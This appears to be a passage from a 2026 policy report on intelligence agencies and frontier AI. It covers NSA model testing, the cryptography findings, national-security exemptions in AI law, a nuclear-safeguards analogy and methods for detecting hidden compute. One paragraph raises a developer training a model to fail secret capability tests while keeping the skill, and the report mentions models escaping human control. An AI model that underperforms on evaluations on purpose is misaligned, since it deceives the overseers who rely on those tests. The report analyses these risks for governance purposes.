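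The statement contradicted the idea behind a pause, though it did not mention one. It quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more accommodating on a podcast the next day. He called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

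On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

The public evidence for each part of the story varies a great deal:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the government | Anthropic, OpenAI and three agencies, on the record |
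| The NSA asked for a pause | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; VandeHei, citing nobody, says the administration asked |
| Anthropic paused in October | One unnamed source |
| Google nearly stopped in November | Two unnamed sources |
| The curve P-256 is affected | Schneier's unnamed source and Valsorda's inference |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, citing nobody |

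The reports of a pause are probably right. Several news organisations published versions of the story within a week, Altman defended the government's authority over such work, and the NSA passed up an easy chance to deny having asked. But the news organisations may have been talking to the same few people.

### Why use an intelligence agency

The NSA knows a great deal about attacking computers. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities and handle an encryption crisis. This claim is too strong if it means that nobody else can test models, since CAISI already does, and the companies also reported their discoveries to CAISI. The claim is more convincing for codebreaking, because a civilian tester with a few dozen staff would struggle to judge whether a new attack on elliptic curves was sound, let alone whether a foreign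 state could run it.

An intelligence agency also knows what its rivals can already do. If a model writes a clever piece of spyware, a civilian tester sees a dangerous ability, but an NSA analyst may recognise a technique that Russian hackers have used for three years, in which case releasing the model changes little. If the analyst instead sees that the model has reinvented something only the NSA had, there is a much better reason to delay the release.

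Secret tests have advantages too. Once a benchmark is public, its questions spread across the internet and into training data, and a model can score well by memorizing the answers. A developer who wanted to avoid the "covered" label could also train a model to fail those questions while keeping the underlying skill. The most realistic hacking tests use real, unfixed security flaws, which no responsible tester would publish.

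The NSA's secure buildings are a weaker reason to have it test models than they seem. The agency can test a model on a classified network, where a foreign spy would find it harder to steal the weights, but in 2026 it had trouble running the newest versions of ChatGPT on such networks because it lacked the chips. If it has to test a model on the developer's computers instead, the developer may be able to read the secret test questions.

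### Attack and defence in one agency

The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones. A model that can find software flaws is useful for both jobs, but for each flaw it finds, the agency must choose between telling the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, and keeping it secret to use for spying. As an examiner, the NSA would see many of these flaws first, and could have the model for up to 30 days before banks and power companies could use it to check their own systems.

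The NSA has both kept software flaws secret and disclosed them. For more than five years it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows with a tool called EternalBlue. After thieves obtained the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The thieves published EternalBlue in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable hundreds of thousands of computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates and took public credit for doing so. Spies could have used that flaw to pass off malicious software as genuine.

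American officials have tried to manage the conflict between the NSA's defensive work and its spying without removing it. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defenders with its signals collectors in 2016, then set up a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. Officials from several departments decide what to do about individual flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the value of keeping a flaw secret against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The NSA runs the secretariat. Soghoian, a long-standing critic of the agency, thinks the process favours secrecy.

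The June order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to find and check software flaws and decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse could speed up repairs considerably, but it gives the NSA early knowledge of flaws that banks and software companies have found. The order does not forbid the agency from exploiting them before they are fixed.

The choice is harder for ciphers than for software. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but replacing a cipher takes years because so many products contain it. Some devices have their cryptography built into the hardware, so the owner has to replace the whole device. Spies can therefore use a mathematical weakness against anyone who still relies on the cipher, long after the weakness is disclosed.

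The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed on whether defence or offence prevailed inside the NSA. The public warning suggests defence, because the agency gave up some of its advantage by telling the world, including its targets, to change their encryption. The reported pause fits either motive. It would keep a dangerous method away from Chinese spies, and it would also keep others from finding and publishing weaknesses that the NSA might want to exploit. The proposed rules could also serve either purpose. According to the two sources in Geo News, the agency wants security clearances for industry researchers doing sensitive work and a first look at significant AI codebreaking results.

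Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Nobody without access to classified information can say. The NSA calls itself the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it knew of differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM designed DES to resist, many years before academics published it. If it knew about these weaknesses too, it left American banks and hospitals relying on flawed mathematics. If it did not, two companies have overtaken it in its own speciality, which somewhat weakens the argument from expertise.

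Critics also doubt that restrictions on research would work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. An unnamed Reuters source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a two-month halt could erase about two-thirds of that lead. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts similarly argued that controls on research would hurt national security.

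Security clearances would also be a problem, because the companies employ many foreign researchers. Some of the cryptographers among them fear that the government will classify their own work and then forbid them to read it. The old rule that made nuclear research "born secret" had much the same effect, but it mostly applied to people inside a government programme, whereas AI companies sell products and hire around the world.

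### Britain and China

Britain has put its model testers outside its signals agency. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release. Unlike the NSA, it publishes many of its methods and results, including those from some joint tests with its American counterpart in the Department of Commerce. It also studies many risks besides hacking, such as biological and chemical weapons and models escaping human control.

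The institute still has close ties to GCHQ. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute, and the government has asked the institute to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The NSA's British counterparts have also said they have access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

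The British arrangement therefore makes the examiner separate from the intelligence services without preventing them from getting the model. Like the NSA, GCHQ must decide whether to disclose each flaw it finds. Since 2018 it has published an outline of how it decides, which starts from a presumption of disclosure. The arrangement's main advantage is that a civilian body can report its findings without exposing anything about GCHQ's operations. It would be less help with a result like the encryption discoveries, where the finding itself is what has to be kept secret.

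Under rules in force since August 2023, China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The Ministry of Public Security helped issue the rules, but the Ministry of State Security did not. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Many of the tests concern political content. The rules do not cover models that a company or ministry keeps for internal use.

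Foreigners can read the Chinese standard, so its criteria are more open than those of the NSA's benchmark. But the standard reveals little about a model's hacking ability, and there is no good public evidence on whether the Ministry of State Security separately tests frontier models for it.

China's treatment of software flaws suggests how such tests might be used. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The Ministry of State Security runs one of China's public flaw databases. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that this database usually published faster than the American one but was slower on some flaws that Chinese state hackers were exploiting. The security ministry later changed some publication dates. If that ministry examined AI models, other governments would have good reason to expect similar behaviour.

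### What another state could learn from a secret result

Suppose that the United States and China agreed to keep models below some level of hacking ability, and the NSA announced that an American model had passed. How much should this reassure Chinese officials? They would have to judge how likely the NSA would be to announce a pass if the model had actually failed:

P(breach | pass) = P(breach) × P(pass | breach) ÷ P(pass)

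Suppose other states began with a 30% suspicion that the model broke the limit. An honest examiner might pass 95% of the models that comply and, because it misses some abilities, 10% of those that don't. A pass from that examiner should lower their suspicion to about 4%. If they thought there was an even chance that the NSA would announce a pass whatever it found, their suspicion would fall only to 19%. If they were sure it would always announce a pass, they would learn nothing and their suspicion would stay at 30%. The quality of the test would hardly matter, because they doubt the examiner. States also know that intelligence services have secretly weakened equipment that other countries bought.

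The announcement would leave out most of what a foreign expert needs, including the questions, the threshold, the score and whether the NSA had changed the threshold since the last test. The expert also could not confirm that the NSA had tested the version the company was using. Developers often give outside customers a model with extra safeguards and keep a less restricted one for themselves, and the two can behave very differently when someone asks for a working attack.

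Bad news is more believable than good news because a government gains little by falsely announcing that its own model is dangerous or that its own encryption is weak, and it may do itself serious harm. After the NSA's warning, Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their moves to new encryption without a public explanation of what was wrong. Foreign governments could also watch what Anthropic and OpenAI did. Companies do not usually bring forward an expensive overhaul of their own systems by several years just for appearances.

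But a secret warning can also help a rival. If Valsorda could narrow down the hidden weakness from a list of algorithms to remove, so could the mathematicians at a foreign intelligence service. Knowing that a problem has a solution makes it much more worthwhile to spend a year and many chips looking for one. If the "covered" label leaked, foreign spies would similarly learn which company's weights are most worth stealing.

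Foreign officials can check some of the NSA's findings themselves. They can download and test open-weight models, and they can often pay for access to commercial ones, directly or through a reseller. They cannot test unreleased models or those running on classified networks, so they would have to rely on the NSA's findings for these. So far the agency has not even said which companies' models it has examined.

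## Do rules on AI apply to security services?

Almost none of the law written for AI applies when an intelligence service tests or runs a model. The main European and UN texts exclude national security or military work by design. In the United States, the AI rules that do cover the services are presidential memoranda, which the next president can cancel. The wording of each exemption determines whether a service's payroll software, a contractor's data centre or a secret training run is exempt.

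### What the texts leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and regulates many others. Article 2(3) keeps the Act away from national security in three ways:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells, supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
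- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market if people inside the EU use the output exclusively for those purposes. An American service can therefore send a German one a warning written by AI without bringing its own system under the Act.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, postponing its duties for high-risk systems among other changes. It did not change Article 2(3), as a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

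The EU had limited power to regulate security services' use of AI, because its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the AI Act's national security exemption is broader than EU law allows. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies when they require private companies to help. The AI Act's exemption also covers private companies, so the court might narrow it. EU data protection law still applies to much of the personal data that services get from companies.

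Another clause of the Act excludes research, testing and development before anyone sells a model or puts it into service. An intelligence service training a model for its own use would therefore be outside the Act even without Article 2(3), at least until it started using the model.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty, for signature that September. The Council has 46 members and is separate from the EU, though the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defence completely. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to national security activities, but may choose to. The drafters added an understanding that exempt activities will respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but gave nobody the job of checking this. A state that does not apply the convention to its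 security services also has no obvious duty to report on them.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security exemption a blanket exemption. The label fits its breadth, since it covers any activity "related to" national security interests, but the services remain bound by other human rights treaties. During the negotiations, ECNL (2023), a European group that defends civil society, pointed out that those treaties allow limits on rights only when the limits are necessary and proportionate. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found from the negotiating documents that the drafters lowered the convention's level of protection as drafting went on.

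The UN General Assembly separates military from civilian AI. Its first general resolution on AI, in March 2024, covered only "the non-military domain". The resolution that set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue has the same limit (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). In the June draft, the limit applied only to the resolution itself (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025). By the draft of 17 July, negotiators had extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. Another General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers only military AI.

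The resolution on the panel does not mention intelligence services, so their position depends on whether they count as military. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, but the CIA and China's Ministry of State Security are civilian bodies, so the panel could in principle study their use of AI. It would not learn much, because its job is to summarise existing research and no state has to give it anything. An American representative still objected to the panel. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, she said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

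### Activities, organisations and systems

A legislator can exempt an activity, an organisation or a system:

- An activity exemption depends on the purpose of the work. The Council of Europe's exemption for national security is of this kind. It covers a contractor who translates intercepts for a service, but probably not the software that the service uses to pay its cleaners.
- An organisation exemption covers everything a particular body does. Britain's Freedom of Information Act leaves MI5, MI6 and GCHQ off its list of public authorities, so nobody can use it to ask them even about their canteens.
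- A system exemption follows particular computers or programs. American law has separate rules for "national security systems", which include computers that agencies use for intelligence work but not ordinary payroll systems.

Exempting a whole organisation would be easiest for an inspector to deal with, because its buildings have addresses, though a government could move more chips into those buildings. Exempting particular systems requires an agreed list of machines. Exempting particular activities is the hardest to police, because the same chips can sort intercepts in the morning and train a model at night, and only the operator knows which they are doing.

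The AI Act exempts AI systems only to the extent that they are used exclusively for national security. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exemption depends on the system's purpose or use, not on the body involved. The EU's own security agencies, such as Europol, get no exemption.

Suppose a company sells an AI system throughout the EU, built on its own general-purpose model. A member state's intelligence service copies it, weights included, onto a classified network to sort intercepts. The guidelines and the Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* reproduces, settle most of what follows:

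| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the system to ordinary customers | Yes |
| The service uses its copy to sort intercepts | No, although the company built it for civilian use |
| The service retrains its copy on old intercepts | No, the exemption covers modified systems |
| A contractor runs the copy for the service | No |
| The service lends the copy to police investigating burglaries | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
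| The company markets one system to both police and spies | Yes for the company, no for the spies' own use |

The company keeps its duties for the model it sells to everyone else, but they are less effective once a copy is on the classified network. For example, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the company cannot see incidents on that network.

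It is less clear whether the Act applies when a company builds a model only for an intelligence service. The Act regulates both AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them, but the exemption for exclusive national security use mentions only systems. The company would probably have to argue that regulating its model interferes with the member state's powers over national security.

Counter-terrorism work is also hard to classify. The EU's highest court treats it as national security, but the Act covers police work to prevent crime and threats to public security. France's domestic service, the DGSI, both collects intelligence and investigates crimes for the courts. A face-recognition search by its officers could be exempt when they are gathering intelligence but covered when they are building a prosecution. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the court can make a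 final ruling on where the exemption ends, and someone would first have to learn of the search and bring a case.

### What governs the services instead

Older surveillance laws still apply. In the United States, a special court approves much of the wiretapping of suspected spies and terrorists inside the country, and congressional committees oversee the agencies. In Britain, a judge must approve a minister's decision to issue most interception warrants. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that GCHQ's earlier system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved the warrants.

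These laws regulate how services collect and handle information about people, so they can restrain a service that wants to read a whole country's messages. But they do not limit the size of a training run or require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

President Biden added rules specific to AI in October 2024 with a memorandum known as NSM-25. In it the White House (2024) promised to protect human rights and privacy, and to prepare the ground for international AI governance. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), listed nine prohibited uses. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

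- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- circulate intelligence reports that relied solely on AI without warning the reader
- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The CIA's report written with no human involvement would have needed such a warning before it went to readers.

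Some of the prohibitions added little to existing law. One barred agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal. The procedures for "high-impact" uses went further. These uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and releasing certain malicious software that could spread by itself. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and make a person clearly accountable. It also had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of these uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for up to a year at a time, but the government had to publish the number of waivers.

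In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancelled NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. The new memorandum's accountability clause forbids the national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these rules. The public text has no list of high-impact uses, no inventory and no required count of waivers. Like the old framework, it gives nobody a right to sue.

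Two further documents were due by 3 September. One is a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements, though President Trump did not order its publication. The other is a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". NSM-25 had a classified annex too, but the public part of the new memorandum is much less specific, so more depends on the new annex. Outsiders cannot tell whether it restores some of the old limits or permits things those limits ruled out.

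The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects that the memorandum removes the old safeguards without replacing them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover many non-citizens. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) praises the accountability clause as unusually clear but finds no dedicated means of enforcing it. The reporting requirements due in September might provide one.

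Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology in Biden's Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change" in Trump's policy on national security AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, he argues that Biden and Trump were both right to make humans in the chain of command answerable for what AI does. He is less sure that anyone will trust this White House to carry out that approach. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks who decides which surveillance is unlawful and wants Congress to write the limits into law.

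Horowitz is right about the principles, and his case is strongest on autonomous weapons, which both presidents left to a separate Pentagon directive. But the procedures matter more for oversight because they give Congress something it can ask to see, such as an inventory. Agencies do not always follow their own rules, even when the rules are public. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that this happened with Pentagon weapons and other AI projects. The finding did not cover the intelligence services, where such checks are harder.

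The two memoranda differ more sharply on international rules. NSM-25 treated AI governance as something the United States should help build. NSPM-11 orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security. American intelligence services might therefore target foreign officials who are drafting an oversight regime meant to cover those services.

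### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with a similar exemption since the 1970s. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to build bombs, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not forbid them to use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as fuel for a submarine. Navies do not want foreign inspectors examining their reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw the material from inspection:

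1. The state tells the agency what it plans. It confirms that the plan breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully, and that it will not use the material for a bomb.
2. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.
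4. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency does not approve the military activity and cannot demand classified details of it.

No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia began negotiating an arrangement for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to get from the United States and Britain. American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and outside experts estimate that one reactor holds around half a tonne. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so one submarine could carry enough for about twenty bombs. China calls the arrangement a loophole. Australia replies that the reactors will arrive sealed and that it will not build the plants needed to turn their fuel into bombs.

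Paragraph 14 is much narrower than the exemptions in AI law. It suspends inspection, but the ban on nuclear weapons remains in force and the agency still knows how much material it is not inspecting. The AI Act's exemption removes the rules themselves and does not require anyone to disclose how much activity is exempt. An AI treaty modelled on paragraph 14 would let a service keep its work secret, but its government would have to declare the number of exempt chips and obey any limit on training.

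That would still be a weaker safeguard than it is for uranium. Inspectors can weigh returned fuel to check whether any is missing, but chips come back unchanged whether they spent three months sorting intercepts or training a forbidden model, and the model's weights fit on a disk. Sealing a submarine's reactor also makes it hard to misuse the fuel without putting the submarine out of action, while a service can switch its chips to a new task in minutes.

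The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not need paragraph 14, because they can keep their weapons programmes and open only civilian sites of their choosing to inspectors. The United States and China, the states that matter most to any AI regime, are among the five. If they insisted on the same privilege for AI, inspectors would have little access to the computing power that worried other governments most.

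### For and against exemptions

The practical case for exemptions is that states would refuse to sign a treaty without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions in the Council of Europe's treaty as the usual concession needed to satisfy many countries. Exemptions can also keep the rules strict for everyone else. If the AI Act had covered spying, governments might have insisted on weaker duties for all users so that their own services could comply.

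Secrecy can also protect lives. The AI Act requires the registration of some high-risk systems and the disclosure of how they work. If a service had to reveal that it could pick out a speaker's voice on a bad line, its targets would stop making calls. Disclosing a model's records might do more harm, because an officer who asks the model for help preparing to meet a source leaves details that could identify the source, who in some countries would be shot.

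These arguments justify secrecy about operations more than exemption from every rule. An inspector can count chips without learning whose calls they process. States have also accepted broad inspections before. Nearly all, including the United States and China, have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no general exemption for military or intelligence sites. It instead limits what inspectors may see, a practice called managed access. But the American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

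Critics add that exemptions keep the public from debating what the services do. Statewatch's *Cop out* argues that secrecy already hides the development of security AI from public view and political debate. This is a serious objection where domestic surveillance is concerned. Exemptions create a further problem for an international regime on dangerous models, because a model that escapes human control is no safer if the NSA trained it.

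The exemption also matters more as governments buy more chips. The table applies the earlier prices and chip speeds to three possible fleets. It assumes the service links all its chips together and stops its other work, so real runs would take longer.

| Exempt fleet | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for a run the size of Grok 3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought with the reprogrammed $800 million | 14,000 | A day | 14 months |
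| Bought with the requested $9 billion | 160,000 | Two hours | Five weeks |
| Bought with the Pentagon's proposed $29.5 billion | 520,000 | 40 minutes | 11 days |

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Even the smallest fleet could exceed that in a day, so exempting the services would defeat the rule from the start. Growth matters more if the limit is near the size of Grok 3's training run. The smallest fleet would then need more than a year to exceed it, which would give other states time to notice, while the largest would need less than two weeks.

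Counting only the computers that an intelligence service owns may miss some of the computing power that is exempt. Under wording like the AI Act's, a company training a model exclusively for a service could be exempt too, and a government could extend the exemption to a commercial data centre by signing a contract. China could do this easily, because its companies must already help the intelligence services. American negotiators who demanded a broad exemption for the NSA would have to offer China the same terms.

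## Could intelligence services detect a hidden AI project?

Suppose a treaty required governments to declare even their intelligence services' AI chips. A government could cheat by leaving a building off its list, and rival services would have to find it. They would probably discover a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips, though perhaps too late, and could easily miss one with a few thousand. A classified building in plain view is a different problem, because outsiders cannot tell what its computers are doing.

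### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues break verification into four checks:

1. The state describes its declared uses of compute accurately.
2. Those uses obey the rules.
3. The declared data centres do no large undeclared work on the side.
4. The state has no hidden data centres, and no large stock of chips scattered over many small sites.

One proposal uses six layers of evidence. In principle, each layer could cover all four checks on its own, so if one failed, the others could still cover them.

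| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters track power use, and inspectors rerun samples of declared work | Imprecise; the analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
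| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Services use spies, hacking and interception | Adversarial, and hard for others to check |

The first three layers rely on technology that engineers have yet to build or test thoroughly. They also do little to locate hidden data centres, and counter them mainly by controlling the chips, for example by tracking each one from the factory or designing it to stop working outside the regime. People, including spies, do most of the searching.

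Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence has many precedents and that a state can use it without the other side's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national services instead of its own inspectors. But they also find spying more adversarial than the other layers, hard for third parties to check, and of unclear effectiveness. They would still leave it to states, because an international agency with permission to spy would be a new threat to everyone's secrets. Countries with weak services could count on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This would work less well when exposing a violation would give away a valuable source.

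A cheat will pick the check that is easiest to defeat, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. The fourth is probably the weakest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part to fail as dangerous models came to need less compute. Scher and colleagues concede that secret facilities might undermine their own draft agreement.

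American intelligence services are already under orders, in NSPM-11, to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI. The order covers the whole "technology stack", which the White House defines to include chips, data centres, networks, models and the security around them. That is most of what a treaty monitor would want to know about. But the order's purpose is to protect American security and competitiveness, and it provides for sharing the results only with allies and partners.

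### Satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, which the building has to release. From above, cooling towers look like rectangular blocks with rows of large fans. Backup generators often stand in lines beside the main hall.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The chips would fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they would need cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test on data centres that nobody had tried to hide, in which image-recognition software found every one above that size and missed all four below it.

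The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows what a trained analyst can learn from commercial satellite images of two very large sites, one in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

The developer at Ajman announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 3 April showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was not close to complete until around August. The study notes that the company may have meant something else by the phrase, but anyone who relied on the press release would have dated the steelwork's completion months too early.

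At Colossus, the pictures showed three electrical substations. One looked about the same size as another with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, and the local utility's figures later supported that estimate. Counting the cooling equipment gave a total of 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, compared with a published figure of 300. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would power between 140,000 and 360,000 chips. The site has about 200,000, which is within the range, but the range is very wide. Photographs from an aeroplane also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

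The pictures could not show the chips, the racks or what the computers were doing. The Federation of American Scientists also found such images poorly suited to discovering an unknown data centre, because data centres vary so much and can look like other large industrial buildings. The analyst knew where both sites were and could compare the pictures with company announcements and the utility's publications. A service looking for a secret project would have less information, but it could take its own, probably sharper, pictures as often as the weather and its satellites' orbits allowed.

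Infrared images could help to show whether a building is in use. The study leaves them to future research, but notes that a commercial heat-sensing satellite launched in March 2026 has a resolution of 3.5 metres, probably enough to pick out hot roofs and working chillers. Burying a data centre would hide its roof but not eliminate its heat. However, steelworks, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres also give off heat, which makes a hidden AI project harder to identify.

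### Electricity records

Investigators can also look for a hidden project's electricity use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates how well this would work in the United States if inspectors had full access to meters and grid measurements. Sixteen H100s, about the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, draw roughly 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 homes, day and night. Few businesses use electricity so steadily, so the chips would stand out if they had their own meter.

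They would be harder to spot behind the meter of a much larger user. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, and works out how many random inspections would be needed. Roughly:

Chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Here n is the number of inspections, N the number of possible hosts and k the number of hidden sites. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would take about 130 sites of 16 chips each, and the United States has about 235,000 possible hosts. About 5,300 inspections over that time would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site, if inspectors always found the chips when they visited the right building. By comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections every year.

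A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 such sites, and catching it would take more than 24,000 inspections a year. Performing 10²⁷ operations at a single site in two years would require nearly 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of power. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask that demand.

These results help a government that is checking its own companies. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used similar methods to cut electricity theft by more than 80%. Much of that theft was by cannabis growers, who had no control over the utility. A government hiding its own AI project would control the meters, the grid records and access to the buildings, so a foreign service would have to steal the records, which someone might have altered.

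### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would watch data centres but put more trust in tracking the chips. They have several reasons:

- Hidden data centres may be too small to find. Developers are learning to spread training over separate sites, so twenty sites with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one with 100,000. Each would use about 6 megawatts, below the level at which satellites are reliable. Even if splitting the work cost 30% more, a determined government could afford it.
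- Most data centres do other work. Inspecting them all would waste time and take foreigners into buildings that run classified networks, often only to find that they contained no AI chips.
- Fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips. Inspectors could count the chips there and follow them to monitored buildings, then use cameras or location checks to make sure they stayed.

This is convincing for new chips, as long as China's factories are included, but less so for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it was looking just for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work, enough for ten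 hidden clusters of 100,000.

Even when the owner is known, chips may not be where the paperwork says they are. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips equivalent to a million H100s reached China, many through other countries, which suggests that sales records can be badly wrong. Intelligence services could help trace chips by comparing shipping documents, bank transfers and customs data from different countries. They would have the most to do at the start of an agreement, because if every new chip went to a monitored building from then on, a hidden project could not grow or replace its broken hardware.

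### Intercepts, spies and defectors

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers, who talk to each other. An intelligence service might intercept an order for transformers from a company with no obvious use for them, or a complaint from an engineer posted to a town with no technology industry. Once the service had a name, it could search years of recordings for it. Language models have made such searches much cheaper. The service could also break into a supplier's computers. The project's machines would be the best source, but a classified network gives hackers few ways in.

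There is no good public estimate of how often this would succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not attempt one, because a careful state can suppress the signals that interception relies on. Interception may also get harder as organisations replace their old encryption, which the NSA urged in December 2026.

Spies and defectors can explain what a building is for, which no photograph can. Their chances depend heavily on how many people know. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on three well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had a 0.5% chance each year of telling a foreign service, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is:

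1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

With 50 people, it falls to 22%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could shrink these teams by automating the engineering, though people would still have to build and repair the data centre. Parshall estimates about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly two repairs a day.

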